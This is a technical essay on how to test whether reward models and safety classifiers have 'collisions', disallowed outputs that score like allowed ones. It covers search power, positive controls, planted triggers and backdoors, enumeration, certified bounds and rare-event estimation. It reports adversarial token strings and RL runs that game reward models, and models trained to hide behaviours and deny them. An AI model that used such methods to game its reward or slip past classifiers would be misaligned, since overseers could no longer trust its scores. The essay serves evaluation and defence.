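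The power of a search is usually unknown, which also weakens the conclusion. Someone who thinks a search is equally likely to have a power of 99% or zero should use the average, 49.5%. A failed search then lowers a 95% probability that a collision exists only to 91%.

### Measuring search power with known cases

Testers can estimate search power with *positive controls*, cases where they already know a collision exists. They run the search without supplying the known collision and count how often it succeeds.

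In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used brute force to build controls for prompt searches, which are test cases known to have a solution. They put short token sequences in front of Wikipedia passages, trying every possible sequence or a random million if there were too many. They recorded which token GPT-2 produced next and chose one that appeared only about once in a million tries. For example, the model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but an unusual context can make it produce a closing bracket. Because brute force had already found at least one sequence that produced the rare token, they could test whether a faster search would find one too.

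Two leading searches of the time, ARCA and GBDA, solved only 11.1% and 3.1% of these control cases. When Carlini and colleagues let them change ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. The same searches had made Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic text, produce toxic words in at most 8% of attempts. Because the searches also missed most of the control cases, their failures on Vicuna are little evidence that it is robust. If a search finds an existing solution 11.1% of the time, its failure lowers a 95% probability that a solution exists only to 94.4%.

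These controls use prompts for a language model, but a collision search needs controls made from answers given to a scorer. Very short answers are one source. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* scored every possible one-token answer, so anyone can check whether a faster search finds the same highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

Strong claims about a search's power require many controls. If a search solves 20 out of 20 controls, its power on similar cases is above 86% at 95% confidence. To show that its power is above 99% at the same confidence, it would have to solve 299 out of 299.

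### Planting a collision

Brute force is impractical for longer texts, but testers can plant a known case. Zimmermann and colleagues do this for image classifiers by replacing only the last layer. They sample slightly altered versions of an image and versions altered as much as the rules permit, then train the new layer to put the two groups in different classes. If the layer separates them perfectly, the more heavily altered images are known errors that the search should be able to find.

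They applied this test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, with a pass mark of 95%. Eleven failed. The search with the coding mistake found an error only 4% of the time, and after the repair it succeeded every time. The other two evaluations passed despite being flawed. One used the search that sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes, a flaw the test can't expose because the planted classifier makes no mistakes at the start. In the other, the planted errors were so common that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time.

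The same idea should carry over to a reward model with the score r = w · h + b, where w is now the weight vector of the last layer. Take an allowed answer and a disallowed answer to the same prompt, and let Δ be the difference between their hidden states. Replace w by

w′ = w − (w · Δ / ‖Δ‖²) Δ.

Then w′ · Δ = 0, so the two answers have exactly the same score, and the rest of the network is unchanged. The tester can start the search from an edited copy of the disallowed answer and see whether it finds that answer or another match. The new weights change other scores too, so the tester should also run a random search to check that collisions haven't become too easy to find.

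### Planted cases may be easier or harder than natural ones

A search's success on planted cases shows how well it finds natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. In a software-testing study, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by running software on huge numbers of varied inputs, for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many planted bugs, including all 72 in one program, but none of the 50 natural bugs available to find. The planted bugs tended to lie near the parts of the program that ordinary inputs reach.

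Planting a fault can also leave traces that a naturally occurring fault would not. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) hid a trigger in each of five language models and asked teams to find text that made the models' answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a reward model. The total reward was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the hidden triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, while the weakest had no useful effect. The two best teams compared the models with one another to see which tokens the planting had altered.

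In the competition that Maloyan and colleagues describe, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model. Most teams found phrases that produced the target outputs almost perfectly, but these were mostly not the planted phrases. The best score for resembling a planted trigger was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for randomly sampled sentences, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The searches were therefore very good at finding phrases that worked, but almost useless for finding a particular trigger. A developer who repairs every collision a search finds could still leave the planted ones untouched.

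In other cases, the planted fault is harder to find than a naturally occurring one. Bogdanov and colleagues' hidden vectors are far beyond any practical search, but an ordinary scorer may have faults that are much easier to find, so a search that fails on such a control could still work well in practice.

The way testers plant a fault can make the same fault harder to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, and to deny them when asked. Behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made behaviours harder to uncover.

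Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of a test and making it easier until the search almost always succeeds. If random sampling then does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative. For a collision search, planting controls in several ways would give a range of estimates of the search's power, and the lowest estimate would be the safest to use in Bayes' rule.

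### When a high cost is enough

If varied and well-funded searches keep failing, collisions are at least hard to find with current methods. That can be enough for a particular use, even if the developer doesn't know whether any collisions exist. Some defences have held up under such searches. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in adversarial training, and one adversarially trained image classifier kept an accuracy of 47% under attack. Four years later, Zimmermann and colleagues still described adversarial training and its variants as the only defences without formal guarantees that had held up over time.

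Failed searches can support a lower bound on the compute a method needs to find a collision, whether or not one exists. If 300 independent runs of a search all fail, the chance of success per run is below 1%, at 95% confidence. Finding a collision by this method would therefore take at least 100 runs on average, or 800 GPU-hours if each run takes 8. Adv-RM's failure after retraining likewise suggests that its kind of attack had come to need a lot of compute.

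A search that takes 800 GPU-hours would deter a casual chatbot user, but 33 GPUs could finish it in about a day. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure in the way cryptography is if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. Each use also takes less compute if one search result works many times. The 100 tokens that fooled Skywork-1.5B on eight solutions also raised its average reward from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions to new problems, with no further search.

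When a reward model is used only inside a company, the optimisation against it is more predictable, because the developer decides how long to train the language model. If trial runs with several times the planned amount of training produce no reward hacking, the developer has a good reason to trust the reward for the planned run. But the trials have to use the same kind of optimisation as the planned run. On Qwen-7B, a gradient search of 1,000 steps found nothing useful, while reinforcement learning found an empty answer with a perfect score in fewer than 100 steps.

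## Methods that can support a claim that no collision exists

A tester can determine whether a collision exists by scoring every output or by proving a bound that covers them all, whereas a failed search leaves the question open. Where neither method is possible, random sampling can at least estimate an upper limit on how common collisions are.

### Scoring every output

Enumeration supports the strongest claim. If a tester scores every output in a finite set and a judge labels each one correctly, the tester knows whether the set contains a collision. The claim holds only for that scorer, prompt, set and number format.

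*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* did the scoring half of this for one-token answers. The team gave ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

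The models disagreed a good deal. A 2-billion-parameter model put "LOVE" first, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer put "freedom" first. The smaller model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the larger one to fragments of code. In a related test, the ten models ranked more than 7,000 things and concepts. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, so they put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. An enumeration that finds no collisions in one reward model is therefore weak evidence that another has none.

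The rankings also contain likely inversions. One 8-billion-parameter model scored ".Nullable", a code fragment, above "love" and "happiness". If the judge rejects code fragments as answers to this question, no minimum score for that model separates good answers from bad ones. But the team didn't sort the tokens into allowed and disallowed classes, so the scores alone can't show that any model is free of collisions. One person labeling 128,000 tokens at five seconds each would need about 178 hours.

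Many different tokens received identical scores. The 3-billion-parameter model gave −10.75 to seven code fragments, including "_headers", ".setText" and ".startsWith". The 2-billion-parameter model gave 3.922 to both "bliss" and "JOY". These ties are harmless because the tied answers belong to the same class under any sensible standard.

The number format probably explains the ties. In bfloat16, neighbouring values are 1/16 apart between 8 and 16, 1/32 apart between 4 and 8, and 1/64 apart between 2 and 4. The published scores fit this spacing, since 3.922 is 251/64 after rounding, and the scores next to −10.75 are −10.6875 and −10.8125. The 3-billion-parameter model's scores averaged about −6.8, and bfloat16 has only 128 values between −8 and −4. If half of the 128,000 tokens score in that range, an average of 500 tokens share each value. A tester who enumerates in 16 bits should therefore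 expect some ties between classes and rescore those in 32 bits.

### Where enumeration ends

The team used greedy coordinate search for longer answers. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the single token "LOVE" had scored 4.562, and the search found a three-token answer that scored 9.445. It also found a three-token answer that scored −12.586, below the lowest single-token score of −9.625. For longer answers to a similar question, the search reached 9.680 when it started from a row of x's and 9.336 when it started from an ordinary sentence, so at least one run missed the best answer.

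Full enumeration soon becomes impossible. The table assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a processor that scores 10,000 short answers a second.

| Answer length | Number of answers | One processor | 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 13 seconds | under a second |
| 2 tokens | 16.4 billion | 19 days | 3 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 quadrillion | 6,600 years | 8 months |
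| 4 tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 850 million years | 85,000 years |

A tester can enumerate longer answers by restricting their wording. A template with ten gaps and four choices for each gap has 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions. The conclusion then applies only to answers that fit the template.

### Proving a bound on every score

A certified bound covers a whole region of inputs without scoring them one at a time. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) aims to prove that a sentence's classification will stay the same whichever letters are mistyped, up to a set number. A computer could enumerate the 63 million or so versions of a 30-letter sentence with exactly three letters changed, but with ten letters changed there are about 3 × 10²¹, which is too many to enumerate in practice.

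Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input number. It then computes a range for every number in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the next layer's, and continues to the score. Suppose a tiny scorer has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose also that x₁ is between 1 and 2 for every output, while x₂ is between 0 and 1 for disallowed outputs and between 3 and 4 for allowed ones.

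| Quantity | Disallowed outputs | Allowed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 |
| h₁ | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| h₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| s | −1 to 3 | 4 to 6 |

No disallowed output can score above 3, and no allowed output can score below 4. A cut-off of 3.5 therefore separates the classes, and the gap rules out even near collisions at any tolerance below 1. The same reasoning applies whenever an upper bound on every disallowed score is below a lower bound on every allowed score.

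The converse fails because the bounds can be wider than the true ranges. The upper bound of 3 for disallowed outputs combines h₁ = 3 with h₂ = 0, but no input produces both. When h₁ is 3, x₁ must be 2 and x₂ must be 1, so h₂ is 1 and the score is 2, which is the true maximum. Now let x₂ be between 1.5 and 2.5 for allowed outputs. Their true minimum score is 2.5, so the classes are still separable. But interval propagation gives a lower bound of 2, and the proof fails because this is below the upper bound of 3 for disallowed outputs.

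### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Each layer adds more of this slack. For example, a layer might turn two numbers a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two such layers in a row return the original a and b, so the true ranges don't grow. But interval propagation treats the two numbers as independent and widens each range by a factor of √2 per layer. After 32 layers, the computed ranges are 65,536 times too wide.

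*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) found that training a network to keep its bounds small makes them much tighter. That helps with shallow networks, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) got no usable result from interval propagation on BERT, a language model with many layers.

Exact verification avoids the slack but can take far too long. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, z), so it is on when z is positive and off otherwise. Once every neuron's setting is fixed, the network is linear on the inputs that produce those settings, and linear programming quickly finds the highest score there. But 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of settings.

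No known algorithm avoids this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. Someone who is given the right settings can check quickly that the score reaches a certain level, but finding those settings can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle made of yes-or-no variables. To see why, give each variable an input x between 0 and 1, and build a score from two kinds of term:

- For each variable, add max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
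- For each condition, such as "A or B or not C", add 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + 1 − c)). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false.

With n variables and m conditions, the score can reach n + m only if some assignment of the variables satisfies every condition. A fast method for finding the exact maximum score of any ReLU network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Some networks can still be easy to verify.

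### How far certification has come

Language models add another difficulty because the softmax in their attention layers links all the tokens in a text. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) sped up one part of the calculation. If a verifier has only a separate range for each of K attention scores, the worst case occurs with every score at one end of its range. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations, but they proved that, after sorting, only K + 1 need checking.

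One test of the method used small models that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, treated each image as 16 tokens, and allowed slight changes to every pixel. The share of images with a proof that these changes can't alter the model's classification rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In a separate test on artificial data, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. A reward model processes hundreds of tokens through dozens of attention layers, so the method is far from able to certify one.

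Smoothing avoids the problem of depth by treating the classifier as a black box. *SAFER* (2020) averages a classifier's verdicts over many random synonym swaps and certifies a text when the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. The 2022 project on causal intervention certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews and 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions. It also reports that SAFER's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% in exchange for some robustness. For a safety classifier, such a certificate would show that no permitted synonym swap gets a particular harmful text accepted, but it would not cover a harmful text with different content.

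### "Disallowed" has no formal definition

The main obstacle is that a proof about every disallowed output needs a precise description of the set of disallowed outputs, which a better verifier would not provide. In the two-neuron example that set was a rectangle, which is easy to describe exactly, but nobody has a precise description of harmful advice or bad answers.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* replaces the missing definition with examples. The team trained three toxicity classifiers, on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the final hidden states of 10,000 toxic texts. Only the last linear layer then needs checking. If the i-th coordinate of the hidden state ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the lowest log-odds of "toxic" in the box are exactly

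z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

For all three classifiers, every configuration of boxes included points that the classifier would accept as harmless. This is only limited evidence of a fault, because the team could not turn these points back into text, and a box may include many hidden states that no text produces. A clean result would also have had limited value, because a single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing, leaving the other 77% without a guarantee.

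The team also modelled the toxic hidden states as a mixture of Gaussians, which gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no certificate. At the cut-off that best balanced false positives and false negatives, certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures depend on how well the fitted distributions match real toxic text.

### What random samples can rule out

Sampling supports a weaker claim, which is about how often failures occur. Suppose a fraction p of the outputs from some source are disallowed and receive a score that allowed outputs receive. The chance that n independent samples contain none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05:

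p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who finds no failures in n samples can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 samples, that bound is 0.3%. If the judge recognises only 60% of disallowed outputs, the bound rises to 5/n, or 0.5%.

A rate with a low upper bound can still be above zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compared sampling with a partial enumeration of a language model's possible answers. Their program builds a tree in which each branch adds a token, and explores the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. Each time it reaches a harmful answer, it adds that answer's exact probability to a running total. The total never exceeds the true probability of a harmful answer, however poorly the program chooses its branches.

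In one test with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 26.4% on the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved that this probability was at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The test counted an answer as harmful if it contained any word on a short list, a precise but crude criterion. The tree search can prove that a failure is possible, but it cannot rule one out while branches remain unexplored.

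The bound from the rule of three also holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a bound from one set of prompts may be badly wrong for another.

Optimisation is meant to change which outputs are likely. Best-of-N sampling can make an output up to N times as likely, so the bound on the failure rate after n clean samples becomes 3N/n. A developer who plans to pick the best of 1,000 answers and wants a failure rate below 1% needs 300,000 clean samples.

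Policy optimisation can do much more damage. Let p be the failure rate before training and q the rate afterwards. If the KL divergence of the new model from the old one is at most K, then

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

A million clean samples from the starting model give p ≤ 0.000003, where p is its rate of bad outputs. With p at that limit, a KL divergence of 1 allows the trained model's rate, q, to reach about 10%, and a KL divergence of 10 allows about 82%. These worst cases arise only if the reward favours the bad outputs and training finds them. But a search for inversions looks for the outputs that a reward favours, so a developer can't use samples from the starting model to dismiss the worst case.

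### Estimating rates that are too low to sample

Showing that a rate is below one in a billion takes three billion samples in which the event never occurs, by the rule of three. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate such rates with less computation. They studied how often random inputs make small language models, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, and kept tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

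Importance sampling draws inputs from a different source, q, in which the rare event is more common. It corrects for the change by weighting each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original source. If the event happens in 10% of the new samples and each of those samples has a weight of 0.00001, the estimated rate is one in a million. One of Wu and Hilton's versions adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient to choose the inputs.

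Their other approach extrapolates from ordinary hidden states without finding an input that produces the token. Their best version splits each hidden state into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 hidden states would give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. A tester could use it to anticipate a failure that no search has found.

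Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, which shows only that the search failed. Extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens.

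Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many hidden states, discards those furthest from producing the token, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly at random. It repeats these steps with a stricter limit each round. If each of six rounds keeps a tenth of the states, the estimated rate is 10⁻⁶. The estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low, which the researchers traced to their assumed distribution fitting the real hidden states poorly.

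Which method is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally, their method did better than extrapolation on two models and tied on the third. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better. The second comparison matters more for a claim that collisions are rare, because a low estimate makes a scorer look safer than it is.

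Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. They created the alternative source by adding a vector to the model's hidden states, which made harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so it can't confirm the accuracy of estimates far below one in 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers use related methods on large production models and notes that some versions need only ordinary API access.

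A collision search could use an attacker such as Adv-RM as the alternative source of outputs, then reweight those outputs to estimate how often the starting model writes the same collisions. But such attackers tend to produce the same kind of collision repeatedly. If 90% of the starting model's collisions are of a kind that the attacker almost never writes, the estimate will usually be about a tenth of the true rate.

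### What to report when a search finds nothing

Most searches on realistic text will end without a proof, so the value of a null result depends on how precisely the tester describes the search. The table gives an invented example for a reward model.

| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Output space | English answers of up to 60 tokens to 50 listed prompts | Collisions may exist in longer answers or on other prompts |
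| Access | Weights and gradients, with scores in 32 bits | A search that sees only scores may miss what gradients reveal |
| Budget | 40 runs per prompt, 2,000 steps each, from random starting texts | A larger search may succeed |
| Objective | Come within 0.05 of the score of a listed allowed answer | A search for the highest score can overshoot a collision |
| Reference judge | Three people who don't see the scores, with their rate of agreement | A judge that misses disallowed outputs can hide a collision |
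| Positive controls | The same search found 18 of 20 planted collisions | Without controls, nobody knows the search power |

With these figures, the tester could say that the search finds more than 71% of collisions like the planted ones, at 95% confidence, and that it found none in the listed output space. The tester should also publish the two controls the search missed, so that other researchers know where to look next.
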